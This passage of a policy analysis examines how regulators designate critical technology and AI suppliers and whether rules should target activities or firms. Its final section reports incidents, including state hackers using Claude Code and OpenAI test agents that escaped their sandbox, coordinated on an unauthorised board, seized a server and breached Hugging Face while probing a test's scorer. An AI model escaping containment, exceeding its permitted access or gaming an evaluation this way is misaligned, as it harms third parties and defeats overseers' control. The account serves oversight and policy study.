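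The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* announced the first four designations, which took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. Form3, a payments technology company, says it spreads its work over several clouds so that payments continue if one fails.

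The Treasury first used its power to designate companies nearly three years after receiving it, and the Bank of England had been monitoring the risk since 2017. A procedure that depends on judgement can deal with a company as unusual as BlackRock. But an AI service could become important to many banks, and perhaps lose that importance, in less time than it took to designate four companies.

### Duties without fines

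Designated suppliers must identify and manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Linklaters (2026) adds that suppliers must assess their own compliance and attend a review meeting every year. The regulators also expect to join exercises in which suppliers rehearse their plans for a serious incident.

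The regulators have wide formal powers. They can demand information, appoint an expert to investigate and, with a warrant, enter premises. They can also direct a supplier to do or stop doing anything they specify, if they consider this necessary or expedient for their objectives. A supplier that follows a direction meant to protect the stability or integrity of the financial system is immune from claims for damages, unless it acts in bad faith or infringes human rights. E would have reason to want the same protection if an AI law required it to cut off customers at short notice.

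The sanctions are weaker. A regulator can publicly censure a supplier that breaks the rules. It can also ban or restrict the supplier's services to financial firms, unless this would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury designated the supplier because losing its services could have that effect, so a complete ban would rarely be lawful. A regulator could still forbid new contracts or attach conditions to one service.

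The act's chapter on critical third parties contains no power to fine. By contrast, under the UK government's plan for critical suppliers to essential services outside finance, regulators can fine a designated supplier, and the supplier can ask a tribunal to overturn the designation.

### A company named, a service supervised

HM Treasury designates companies "at the entity rather than the service level", according to its guidance. For example, it named Google Cloud EMEA Limited rather than Google as a whole. The regulators supervise only some of what a designated company does, and the Treasury tells each company which of its services it considers systemic.

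All but one of the regulators' rules apply only to those systemic services. The exception requires suppliers to be open with the regulators and raise possible problems early. The regulators are therefore not concerned with a failure in a part of the business that British financial firms do not use, unless it endangers a systemic service.

A designation can be narrow, as BlackRock's is. The company is best known for managing investments, but the Treasury was interested in Aladdin, the software platform that other financial institutions use to manage theirs. Reuters' *Le Royaume-Uni désigne la plateforme Aladdin de BlackRock et Bloomberg* identifies the designated company as BlackRock Financial Management. The designation does not bring BlackRock's own investment decisions under the regime.

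A developer with a cloud business would be in a similar position. If many British banks came to rely on Google's Gemini models through Google Cloud, the regulators could treat that access as a systemic service. They could ask what happens when it fails and how quickly Google can restore it. Their rules would still not cover the training of the next Gemini model, although the act lets them demand information from other companies in the same group if they reasonably need it.

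### What the Treasury Committee asked for

Neither the nine British designations nor the DORA list includes any company whose main business is developing AI models, but a parliamentary committee has asked the Treasury to designate some.

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year (Regulation Tomorrow, *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, 2026). It also wanted the Bank of England and the FCA to run stress tests designed for AI. The committee considered British financial firms "overly reliant" on a few American technology companies (Mortgage Solutions, *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks*, 2026). An Amazon Web Services outage had already disrupted Lloyds and Halifax,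 two large British banks (City AM, *UK financial system exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks*).

In April the Treasury replied that it was gathering evidence for possible designations, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). After the July announcement, the committee welcomed the cloud designations and, according to Lewis Silkin, added that the government might need to designate specific AI firms as the financial sector used more AI. With a few weeks left in the year, the Treasury had designated cloud providers but no companies that mainly sell models.

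A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA shows why the committee is worried. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that the survey found outside suppliers provide 53 percent of the AI systems that financial firms consider most important, up from 35 percent in 2024. Of the firms, 24 percent claim deep knowledge of the AI systems they buy, compared with 77 percent for those they build. Forty percent rate their dependence on critical outside suppliers as a high or severe concern, and 63 percent expect to do so within three years.

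These figures show that financial firms buy more of their important AI than they used to, but not whether they buy it from the same supplier. The figure would be 53 percent whether fifty banks used fifty suppliers or all used one. A system can also be important to one bank but not to the financial system, a distinction the Bank of England makes in its criteria. The firms rated only about 7 percent of their AI systems as highly important. The survey is a good reason to find out which models these systems use, but it gives little support for designating a particular model company now.

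From 2027, British financial firms must report more detail about their suppliers, according to Linklaters. This may provide better evidence, but a register of contracts may still miss a model that a software company has built into a product without telling customers which model it uses.

### The six firms under a dependence test

The Treasury could designate E under the existing British test, which covers services of any kind, if enough banks used E's chatbot for essential work and could not replace it quickly.

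Developer A would be much harder to designate, no matter how many banks used its model. The Treasury can designate only a person who provides services to financial firms, and A has only published a file. If A closed, existing copies of the model would keep working. Host C provides a service, but an outage there would mostly delay new installations and updates. Fine-tuning service D is similar, because banks could keep using the models it had already altered. Customer B, which also altered a model, would be subject to the test only if it provided services to financial firms itself.

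F might matter most, but if its only customer is E, it provides no service to a financial firm. The British wording therefore fits F badly, and the regulators would have to deal with it through E. DORA's rule on subcontractors avoids this problem.

If E fails, another operator can run the same open-weight model, probably within days, so dependence on E is weaker than dependence on the only company that runs a closed model. But switching operators helps only if E's failure was an outage, because a fault in the weights affects every operator running them.

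### Forty-five million users

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Commission designates an online platform or search engine as "very large" if it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The company then has four months to comply with the rules for that category. A service loses the designation if it stays below the threshold for a year.

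These services must assess their systemic risks at least once a year and reduce them. Under the DSA, these risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health and children. The services must also pay for an annual independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover. Unlike DORA, the DSA deals with what people see and do on a service that is working normally.

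ChatGPT passed the threshold in 2025, at least for its search function. OpenAI counted an average of about 41 million monthly EU users of that function in the six months to March, and about 120 million in the six months to September. Late that year the Commission was examining whether to designate it. The harder questions were what kind of service ChatGPT was, and whether a designation should cover the whole chatbot or only its web search.

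The DSA's heaviest duties apply only to search engines and to platforms that store users' material and spread it to the public. A chatbot that looks up answers on the web resembles a search engine, but one that answers only from its weights fits neither description well. E has 20 million users, so it would fall below the threshold anyway. Even with 60 million in the EU, it might not be covered if its chatbot never searched the web. C fits the description of a platform more easily, because it displays uploaded models to the public. F stores its customers' data privately, so it would not count as a platform at any size.

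The user test is quick and hard to dispute, but rather crude, since it counts a person who asks for a recipe once a month the same as a clinic that uses the service all day.

### Cloud companies and the Digital Markets Act

Another EU law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), treats dependence as a competition problem. It places duties on "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it is large enough financially and its service has had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years. The AI Act also treats 10,000 business users as a sign that a model has a high impact.

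The DMA covers cloud computing, but its test based on user numbers suits cloud services poorly. Their customers are mostly businesses, and people who use a banking app seldom know which cloud service it runs on. A cloud service can be essential to a whole economy even if it has few end users of its own.

The DMA lets the Commission designate a company as a gatekeeper after a market investigation, even if the company falls below the thresholds. On 18 November 2025, the day the DORA list appeared, the Commission opened two such investigations, into Amazon Web Services and Microsoft's Azure, aiming to finish them within about twelve months. In a third investigation, it is examining whether the DMA's duties suit cloud services, given complaints about poor compatibility between clouds, restricted access to data, bundled products and unfair contracts.

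Under the DMA, a gatekeeper must, among other things, let customers move their data and must not tie certain services together. Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover, or 20 percent for repeated offences. DORA tries to make a supplier safer to depend on. The DMA's duties could also reduce systemic risk, as a side effect, by making a supplier easier to leave. If a bank could move from one cloud to another in a day, supervisors would have less reason to treat either as critical.

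The Commission is also preparing a Cloud and AI Development Act. When it announced the Act in April 2025, its aims were to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and to secure European cloud services for especially sensitive uses. The Act also responds to dependence, in this case Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers. It could help if an American company withdrew its services or a foreign government ordered it to. It would help less with ordinary outages, such as power failures, which can also happen at European data centres.

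| Regime | Target | Trigger | Who decides | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Technology suppliers to EU financial firms | Serious effect of a failure, reliance for critical functions, lack of substitutes | Three EU financial authorities | Cooperate with examinations; follow recommendations or explain why not |
| UK critical third parties | Suppliers of any service to UK financial firms | A disruption could threaten financial stability or confidence | The Treasury, usually on regulators' advice | Manage risks to systemic services, assess compliance yearly, communicate during incidents |
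| Digital Services Act | Online platforms and search engines | 45 million monthly users in the EU | European Commission | Assess and reduce risks to society, pay for audits, give researchers data |
| Digital Markets Act | Companies with services such as search, app stores or clouds | Financial size and user numbers, or a market investigation | European Commission | Allow switching, avoid tying services, treat business users fairly |

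### Outages, misuse and loss of control

If the Treasury designated E and E complied perfectly, E would have spare capacity in a second data centre, a tested recovery plan and a list of the suppliers it depends on. A criminal could still use its chatbot to find flaws in hospital software. This would not be a resilience failure, because E would have answered every query promptly.

The same is true of loss of control. An AI agent that broke into other companies' computers from E's service would not necessarily interrupt that service. The regulators might take an interest if the agent attacked a bank, and their power to give directions is worded broadly enough that they might try to use it. However, the FCA describes the regime as limited to the resilience of services provided to financial firms. A supervisor hired to check recovery plans is also unlikely to know how to test a model for dangerous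 abilities.

Some resilience duties would help anyway. Better defences against intruders make it harder to steal the weights of a closed model. A list of suppliers would show investigators the model that E was running and where it came from. Staff who have rehearsed for an outage already know whom to call at the regulator. An AI law could build on these arrangements, but it would have to add the tests, the monitoring of misuse and the power to restrict a model.

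Faulty answers fall somewhere in between. If B's fine-tuning makes the model misread income figures, and forty banks use E's service to check loan applications, all forty make the same mistake even though the service never goes down. The British test covers a "failure in, or disruption to" a service, so the Treasury could reasonably count this as a failure. But a second data centre or a rival operator with the same weights would repeat the error. Somebody would have to test the model's answers to catch it.

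A dependence trigger would also select the wrong firms for some dangers. An operator with 300 customers and a very capable model might help one of them build a weapon, but hardly anyone would notice if the operator closed. The DSA's duties come closer to addressing misuse than the financial rules do, because they cover public security and illegal content, but they too apply only to services with a huge audience.

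Resilience and safety can conflict. A resilience supervisor wants E's chatbot to restart automatically on other machines when the first ones fail. But if an agent were out of control, officials would want E to be able to stop every copy at once. The designers would need to let authorised staff override the automatic restart.

Officials would also hesitate to order a shutdown that cut off clinics and payroll offices, and they might wait longer the more organisations depended on E. A duty to prepare customers to switch to another model would make the order easier to give. The duty would have to require a model with different weights, because a copy of the dangerous one would not help.

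## Whether designation should follow activities or legal form

HM Treasury designates a critical supplier by naming a company, but the regulators supervise only some of that company's services. This arrangement is a compromise in an old dispute among financial regulators. Some would write rules for an activity, such as handling payments, and apply them to everyone who does it, while others would write rules for particular firms.

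Three economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, think imprecise language has confused this dispute. In *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022) therefore classify rules by what they constrain. An activity-based rule limits one activity, regardless of what else the firm does. For example, if a rule caps home loans at 80 percent of the house's value, nobody may lend more than $400,000 on a $500,000 house, whether or not the lender also sells insurance.

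An entity-based rule limits a combination of activities inside one firm. Capital requirements are the standard example, because they link how a bank funds itself to what it lends. If the minimum is 8 percent, a bank with $100 billion of risk-adjusted loans needs $8 billion of capital. The rule still aims to protect lending and other activities the economy needs, but it does so indirectly, by making the bank less likely to fail and limiting the damage if it does. Borio and colleagues count any disruption that could affect financial stability as a failure, not just insolvency.

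### When an activity can fail on its own

The longer version of the paper, also called *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (2022), argues that activity-based rules make sense when an activity can fail even though the firms performing it do not, and entity-based rules when the failure of firms causes the activity to fail. Borio and colleagues add that activity-based rules are practical only if regulators can control the activity effectively without considering the rest of the firm.

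Banks rarely meet that condition. Taking deposits that customers can withdraw at any time is fairly safe, and so is making 25-year loans, but a firm that uses the deposits to fund the loans can collapse in a week. That is why entity-based rules are central to financial regulation.

Misuse of AI looks more like the failure of an activity than of a firm, because a company can stay profitable and online while a criminal uses its chatbot. Misuse therefore calls for activity-based rules, such as a duty to screen requests. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute other risks to developers, such as poor security or a disbanded safety committee. Those risks concern the firm as a whole and call for entity-based rules.

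Borio and colleagues see no need to choose between rules for activities and rules for entities. A cap on home loans and a capital requirement reinforce each other, since the cap reduces bad loans and the capital absorbs losses on those that still go bad. An AI law could likewise make every operator screen for a few dangers and also make large developers protect their safety staff from commercial pressure. But two sets of rules cost more than one, which matters more for E than for a large bank.

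One objection to the slogan "same activity, same risk, same regulation" is that it assumes the activity is the source of the risk. Two firms may perform the same activity while only one combines it with something that makes that firm's failure dangerous.

### Equal treatment of competitors

Borio and colleagues argue that activity-based rules meant to reduce systemic risk should be stricter for some competitors than for others, although many people expect activity-based rules to treat competitors equally. A company that handles half of a country's payments should face stricter rules than one that handles a thousandth, because an interruption at the larger company would do more harm. The larger company then has higher costs for the same activity.

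Legislators have to choose between giving operators different duties based on size and giving them all the same duties, which take a larger share of a smaller operator's revenue. Suppose every operator of developer A's model must review suspicious conversations, and those with more than 10 million users must also staff an incident team at night. E, with 20 million users, would have to pay for the night team, while a rival below the threshold would not. If the duties were uniform, a compliance cost of $500,000 would take 0.5% of revenue from an operator that earns $100 million and 50% from one that earns $1 million.

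A rule that protects each firm separately can make the whole system less safe. Borio and colleagues give the example of minimum liquidity requirements for investment funds, which lead funds to hoard cash in a crisis and so make market swings worse. AI rules could have a similar flaw. If every operator had to switch to a backup model within an hour of a serious incident, and most had chosen the same backup, the firm running it might collapse under the extra demand.

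### Legal form as a separate question

Neither definition depends on a firm's legal status. Yet Borio and colleagues mention in a footnote that caps on home loans may in practice apply only to certain kinds of firm, notably banks. In that case, the cap still concerns one activity, but whether a firm must follow it depends on its legal form, so a lender without a banking licence can make a loan that a bank must refuse.

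| Kind of rule | Example in finance | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Activity-based | Nobody may lend more than 80 percent of a house's value | Everyone who runs an advanced model for others must report serious incidents |
| Entity-based | A lender's capital must be in proportion to the risk of its loans | A group that trains models and also hosts other people's must keep the two businesses' access systems apart |
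| Legal-form | Licensed banks may not lend more than 80 percent of a house's value | Only "providers" must report serious incidents |

Limiting a rule by legal form does little harm if nobody may perform the activity without the right status. *Big tech regulation* (Ehrentraud, Lloyd Evans and colleagues, 2022) uses "regulated activity" to mean something only a licensed firm may do. A rule for licence holders then covers everyone who does it lawfully. AI has no such licence, and anyone can run an open-weight model, so a rule for providers misses everyone else who runs one.

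A firm becomes a "provider" under the AI Act through its own conduct and needs no licence, so the term is not quite a status like "bank". But some of the conditions are formal, such as whose name is on the model.

An entity-based rule can apply regardless of legal form. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute, for example, would presumably cover a university or charity that spent enough on advanced AI research. Its trigger measures a single activity, research, but the resulting duties can extend to everything the organization does. The label "entity-based" obscures this useful distinction between what triggers coverage and what the duties apply to.

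### Restoy's case for more rules on firms

Regulators had a reason to return to the dispute when large technology companies moved into payments and lending. Some observers wanted to rely more on activity-based rules, so that a technology company would follow the same rules as a bank when it did the same thing. In *Fintech regulation* (2021), Fernando Restoy of the Bank for International Settlements argued for relying more on entity-based rules instead. He saw little room to make the requirements for different firms more alike without sacrificing more important goals. He also expected entity-based rules for large technology companies, such as rules on competition and operational resilience, to reduce unfair competition.

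Restoy developed the argument with Ehrentraud and other colleagues in 2022, pointing out that technology groups already follow many activity-based rules through their licensed subsidiaries. These rules are also less effective at preserving financial stability than the requirements that apply to banks and insurers as firms. The greatest dangers come from combining activities within one group, which may use the same customer data and computers for shopping, advertising and payments. A payments licence does not cover those connections.

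Ehrentraud and colleagues propose two remedies. Under "segregation", the group puts its financial business into a separate part and limits what that part shares with the rest. Under "inclusion", the law creates a new category for the whole group and makes the parent company responsible for matters such as governance and resilience. They consider segregation simpler and bolder, and inclusion easier to adapt to particular risks. Borio and colleagues also think activity-based rules will generally not be enough for such companies, and suggest a holding company with separate legal entities for its financial activities.

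The papers' argument is persuasive for a group like Google, which trains models, rents out chips and runs a chatbot, but it hardly applies to a host with nine employees and no other business. It also relies mostly on reasoning about how these groups work, since few regulators had tried such rules when the papers appeared.

### Four designations in the United States

American financial regulators have tried designating individual firms, with discouraging results. During the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, large companies that were not banks got into trouble and damaged much of the financial system. Congress responded in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 by creating the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators led by the Treasury Secretary. Under section 113, the Council can place a "nonbank financial company" under Federal Reserve supervision.

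The Council may designate a company if the company's financial distress, or features such as its size, connections or "mix of the activities", could threaten the country's financial stability. That phrase, which the Federal Register (2026) reproduces from the act, is close to Borio and colleagues' definition of an entity-based rule. Two-thirds of the Council's members, including the Treasury Secretary, must vote for a designation.

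Section 113 lets the government supervise a firm somewhat as it would a bank, even if the firm has no banking licence. Status still matters, because the company must be primarily engaged in financial activities. E would not qualify, however many banks used its chatbot. Another part of the act lets the Council designate certain payment, clearing and settlement activities as systemically important, so American law already provides for designating activities as well as firms.

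In 2013 and 2014, the Council designated the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and General Electric's finance company. None is still designated, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Proposed FSOC Changes to Nonbank SIFI Designation Guidance* (2026). MetLife challenged its designation in federal district court and won, and the Council dropped its appeal after a change of administration. The Council voted to remove the other three designations.

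Critics of these designations complained that competitors could keep selling the same products without the added costs. Since then, the Council has rewritten its guidance roughly each time the administration has changed.

| Guidance | Preferred approach | Weigh costs and benefits first? | Assess how likely the firm is to get into distress? | What counts as a threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Individual firms | No | No | A lower threshold than in 2019 |
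| 2019 | Activities first | Yes | Yes | Severe damage to the wider economy |
| 2023 | Neither has priority | No | No | Substantial impairment of the financial system's ability to support the economy |
| 2026 proposal | Activities first | Yes | Yes | Severe damage to the wider economy |

FSOC's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) gives the Council's reasons for changing its approach. Putting activities first meant waiting for other regulators to act while a risk grew. Nobody could reasonably estimate the benefit of preventing a crisis that might never happen. And if the Council announced that a company was likely to get into distress, its customers and lenders might rush to withdraw their money, causing that distress.

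Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defends the return to the 2019 approach, arguing that the Council should look first at risky practices across markets, "rather than single out individual firms" (ABA Banking Journal's *FSOC proposes new guidelines for determining nonbank risks to financial stability* (2026)). The proposal also adds an "off-ramp". After a preliminary review, the Council would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take, and would expect them to address the material risks within 180 days. Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) concludes that the path to designation would become longer and narrower.

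The Council voted for the proposal in March 2026 but had not published a final version by early December, so the 2023 guidance still applies. In July it heard a summary of the public comments and promised to "continue to work toward finalizing the guidance", according to U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). In September it voted only on its budget and the minutes of the previous meeting, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring* (2026).

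The choice of guidance has made little visible difference to the number of designations. CIGFO, a group of government inspectors, reviewed December 2019 to July 2024 in its *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026). The Oversight Council selected no companies for designation in that time, and its designations committee, which was supposed to meet every quarter, never met. But the 2023 guidance was in effect for only about six months of the period, so the audit is a poor test of it.

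### What an AI authority could learn from the Council

An AI law that required the authority to weigh costs and benefits before each designation would run into the problem the Council described in 2023. Suppose an accident at a certain developer would cost $1 trillion and supervision would prevent it. If the chance of the accident is one in 1,000 each year, supervision is worth $1 billion a year. If the chance is one in 10,000, it is worth $100 million. If supervision costs $300 million a year, it is justified at the first probability but not the second, and no one can tell which is right for an accident that has never happened. A legislature could still ask for an estimate of costs, so that officials notice an unreasonable burden, without requiring the benefits to exceed the costs before a developer is designated.

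The fear of a run is less relevant to AI. A run on one bank can drain money from other banks, but customers who leave E because officials are examining it do not drain money from other operators. They might overload a rival's service for a few days.

The Council's "activities-based approach" is also narrower in practice than its name suggests. The Council identifies a risky practice and asks the responsible regulator to deal with it. It can also publish nonbinding recommendations. The regulator might respond with an activity-based rule or with stricter supervision of certain companies, which Borio and colleagues would call entity-based. If no regulator is responsible for the market, the Council can only recommend legislation to Congress.

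An AI authority that put activities first would often be unable to proceed, because hosts, fine-tuning services and compute providers mostly have no regulator that supervises them for systemic risk. Putting activities first makes sense only if someone already has the power to regulate them. A statute could grant that power by stating which activities bring a firm under which duties. The authority would then not need to vote on each firm, and a new administration could not release all of them by removing their names from a list, though it could still enforce the statute weakly.

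### Three affiliates with $400 million each

Legal form also matters when a firm can divide itself into several companies. Suppose three companies with the same parent each spend $400 million a year on advanced AI research. Each is well below the $1 billion threshold in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute, although the group spends $1.2 billion.

In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) use "avoision" to describe behaviour that follows the wording of a law but defeats its purpose. They look for ways that firms might do this under the EU's AI Act, by escaping its scope, claiming an exemption or moving into a category with lighter duties. They cite an estimate that compliance could add as much as 17 percent to development costs, so avoiding the Act could save a company enough to cover large legal fees.

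The Act was too new to offer many examples of avoision in practice, so the examples used here are older ones from other industries. Chrysler designed a 2001 vehicle so that American environmental rules would treat it as a light truck, a category with easier requirements. But light trucks were subject to an import tax, so the company imported the vehicles as passenger cars and then removed the rear seats to turn them back into trucks.

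A common-control test defeats the simple version of the three-company scheme. The test adds up the spending of all companies that the same parent controls, as the FRONTIER Act would, which puts the group $200 million over the limit. The parent should also be responsible for meeting the duties. Otherwise it could keep the model in one subsidiary and the safety staff in another, and neither could meet the duties alone.

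The group's total must exclude payments between its affiliates. If the three accounts add up to $1.2 billion, but $250 million of that is a fee one affiliate paid another for research, the group has spent only $950 million on research and is rightly below the limit.

A more determined parent could sell 55 percent of one affiliate to outside investors while keeping an exclusive right to use its models. A test based only on majority voting rights would then exclude that affiliate and count $800 million. A broader test would be based on who directs the research and who receives the results. A large investment alone should not count as control, because five rival developers with nothing in common except a fund that owns a fifth of each would then be treated as one group.

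### Three small companies with no common owner

If host C, fine-tuning service D and inference operator E are small, have different owners and do no frontier research of their own, a common-control test would not count them together. Treating their contracts as control would be too broad, because it would make every customer of a cloud company part of that company's group.

These firms can still cause a serious problem together. An anonymous customer might have D remove the refusals from A's model and then upload the result to C. E might then offer it to the public because it is popular. The activity has failed, even though all three firms remain healthy and their computers work. Designating C by name would achieve little, since the customer could upload the model to another small host the next day. Only rules on hosting, fine-tuning and running models would apply to all three firms and to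 whoever replaced them.

Even activity-based rules might fall short if each covered only its own activity. D could test the altered model, find that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and file the result where neither C nor E would see it. Borio and colleagues define entity-based rules by the combination of activities inside a firm, but here separate firms create the combination without planning it. The rules would therefore have to require information to accompany the model. D could attach its test results to the file, C could display them, and E would have to read them before offering the model to anyone.

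### One company with a cloud, a model and a repository

A single company could rent out chips, train its own open-weight model and run the repository where other developers publish theirs. Nvidia would come close to this if it completed its purchase of Hugging Face. One way to test whether such a company needs entity-based rules is to ask which dangers would remain if three unrelated companies owned the businesses and each obeyed the rules for its own activity.

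Separate ownership would not reduce the risk that a company's model helps people make weapons, so an activity-based rule is enough for that risk. But separate ownership would remove the conflicts of interest that arise when a host judges its parent's models or a compute provider checks its parent's figures.

Shared computer systems are harder to judge. Suppose each business has a 2 percent chance of a serious break-in each year. If three separate companies run the businesses and the break-ins are independent, the chance of at least one is about 5.9 percent, but the chance that all three happen in the same year is only 8 in a million. If one company runs all three and one administrator's account opens everything, there may be a 2 percent chance of a break-in that exposes customers' training runs, unreleased weights and the files millions of people download. The combined company might therefore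 have fewer but much worse break-ins.

Combining these activities in one company also has advantages. The company could link a dangerous upload to the account that rented the chips used to make it. Separate firms could do this only by exchanging confidential records. A shared security team may also be better than three small ones.

Ehrentraud and colleagues' two remedies suit different parts of this problem. Segregation suits decisions about access and removal. The repository could have its own administrators and passwords, and a manager whom the parent may not overrule when someone reports one of the parent's models. Inclusion suits security standards and the tracing of uploads, where the businesses benefit from working together and the parent should answer for all the businesses. Complete separation would guard against conflicts of interest but lose these benefits.

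### Sample triggers for the six firms

An activity-based law covering the whole chain would need a separate trigger for each activity. In the drafts below, "listed model" means a model on the European Commission's list of models with systemic risk, or an altered version of one.

| Firm | Sample trigger | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| A, developer | Carries out or pays for the training during which a general-purpose model's total passes 10^25 FLOP | Assess, reduce and report systemic risks |
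| F, compute provider | Supplies one customer with chips capable of more than 10^24 FLOP within 90 days | Identify the customer and keep records |
| C, host | Lets the public download a listed model or a file that alters one | Record who uploaded it; remove it after a justified notice |
| B, downstream modifier | Changes the weights of a listed model and gives outsiders the result | Run a standard safety test before and after |
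| D, fine-tuning service | Offers the public machines and software that change the weights of a listed model | Run the same test and attach the results |
| E, inference operator | Answers outsiders' requests with a listed model, using software it controls | Screen for a few dangers; report serious incidents |

The developer's trigger depends on who takes the model past 10^25 FLOP. Suppose A divided its training among five unrelated firms that each added 8×10^24 FLOP in turn. The second firm would cross the threshold and owe the developer's duties, and A would owe them too if it paid for that firm's work. Once the model was on the list, the last three firms would fall under the trigger for modifiers. B does not owe the developer's duties because the model had passed the threshold long before B began fine-tuning it. A rule that added inherited computation to everyone's total would put B in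 the same class as A after eleven hours of fine-tuning.

A developer could still avoid this trigger by training a small model on a large one's answers. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4×10^23 FLOP, and generating those tokens with A's model takes another 1.6×10^24. The total is about 2.4×10^24, a quarter of the threshold, even though the small model may have acquired many of the large one's abilities. Officials would need the power to add such a model to the list individually.

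The compute provider's trigger uses the chips' maximum speed, so F can calculate from the bill whether a customer has reached it. At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, 10^24 FLOP costs about $830,000. A developer like A, whose chips run at 40 percent of maximum speed, would need more than 100 providers to keep each below the limit. Using front companies would be easier, so F would have to find out who ultimately owns its customer. The trigger would also cover film studios, drug companies and weather services. That is tolerable if F only has to check identities and keep some records, but it would be excessive if F had to investigate what these customers were doing. The trigger would miss developers that own their chips unless the law treated them as their own suppliers.

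Host C could try to avoid its trigger by sharing files only through a password-protected link and giving 50,000 people the password. The law should therefore count a download as public if almost anyone can get access by asking. A site like CivArchive, which only links to files elsewhere, would also avoid the trigger. The larger worry is that the rule would cover too many companies. An ordinary storage company may hold an encrypted copy of a listed model without knowing it, so the duty should begin only when a host knows what the file is or receives a notice.

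The modifier's trigger leaves out a hospital that fine-tunes a model for its own staff and a criminal who keeps an altered model private, but it would cover a student who publishes a version that writes better recipes. For a job of B's size, one run of the automatic test described earlier would cost about $34 in computing, which is affordable if the regulator supplies the test. B could avoid the trigger by publishing its training examples and a script instead of the altered weights. Anyone with $2,100 and half a day could then rebuild the model. Closing this gap would mean regulating the publication of text, including research on how fine-tuning weakens safeguards, and would probably do more harm than leaving it open.

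D might stop renting out machines, sell only its software and send customers to F. Its trigger would then no longer apply. Deleting the words "machines and" would fix this, but the trigger would then cover everyone who writes a free training program. The compute provider's trigger would not fill the gap either, because B's job uses chips capable of about 2.5×10^21 FLOP, 1/400 of the limit. For open-weight models, then, D's trigger would mostly reach customers who value convenience, including many who weaken a model's safeguards by accident.

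E's trigger has no minimum size, so E could not escape it by dividing the service among several companies. But the trigger also covers a village sports club that runs a listed model to answer questions about fixtures. The club could satisfy a light duty by using a free screening program, but it could not afford trained reviewers. A legislature would therefore want stricter duties to apply only above some level, perhaps 10 billion tokens a day, a quarter of what E serves. E could then divide itself into five companies that each serve 8 billion. The regulator would have to add their totals together using the same common-control test that covers the three research affiliates, so even a rule about one activity would sometimes depend on who owns the firm.

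## What recent incidents show about who could act

Each position on whom the rules should cover assumes that a particular firm can see a harm developing and stop it. Since November 2025, companies have disclosed enough incidents, nearly all of them cyberattacks, to check that assumption.

### Spies on Anthropic's own service

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude Code programming tool to attack about thirty companies and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, spent about ten days working out its extent, closed the accounts it found and warned the victims.

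Anthropic had trained the model, but it caught the hackers because it also ran the model. The case therefore supports duties on operators at least as much as duties on developers. If the hackers had used an open-weight model through inference operator E, only E could have done what Anthropic did. However, the hackers posed as security testers and reached some targets before Anthropic stopped them. Almost everything known about the campaign also comes from Anthropic.

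### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was both developer and operator when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on two models, an internal research model and the commercial GPT-5.6 Sol, with the usual safeguards switched off. In an August technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to the research model, which it never intended to release. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they reached it and, between 11 and 13 July, took credentials, some private data and four private code repositories from Hugging Face.

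Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mostly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many of them had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board.

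OpenAI had several chances to stop the incident. In late May, an internal team saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. Staff traced an alert on 27 June to the test but advised that it could continue. After a second alert on 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of an internal software server. They took the server offline, made some repairs and resumed the tests two days later. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand the message board's significance at the time.

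Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring and removed the agents from its systems. But its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, states that the company did not know which model was behind them. Hugging Face also reported the intrusion to the police. OpenAI contacted it on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, after another alert at OpenAI, the two companies found that they were investigating the same stolen credentials.

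The victim could protect its own systems, but only OpenAI could shut down the agents. OpenAI had the authority to do so on 27 June but had no procedure for getting the relevant information to the people who needed it. Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulators to examine company-wide weaknesses of this kind. A rule triggered by a model's release or its number of users would not have covered the research model.

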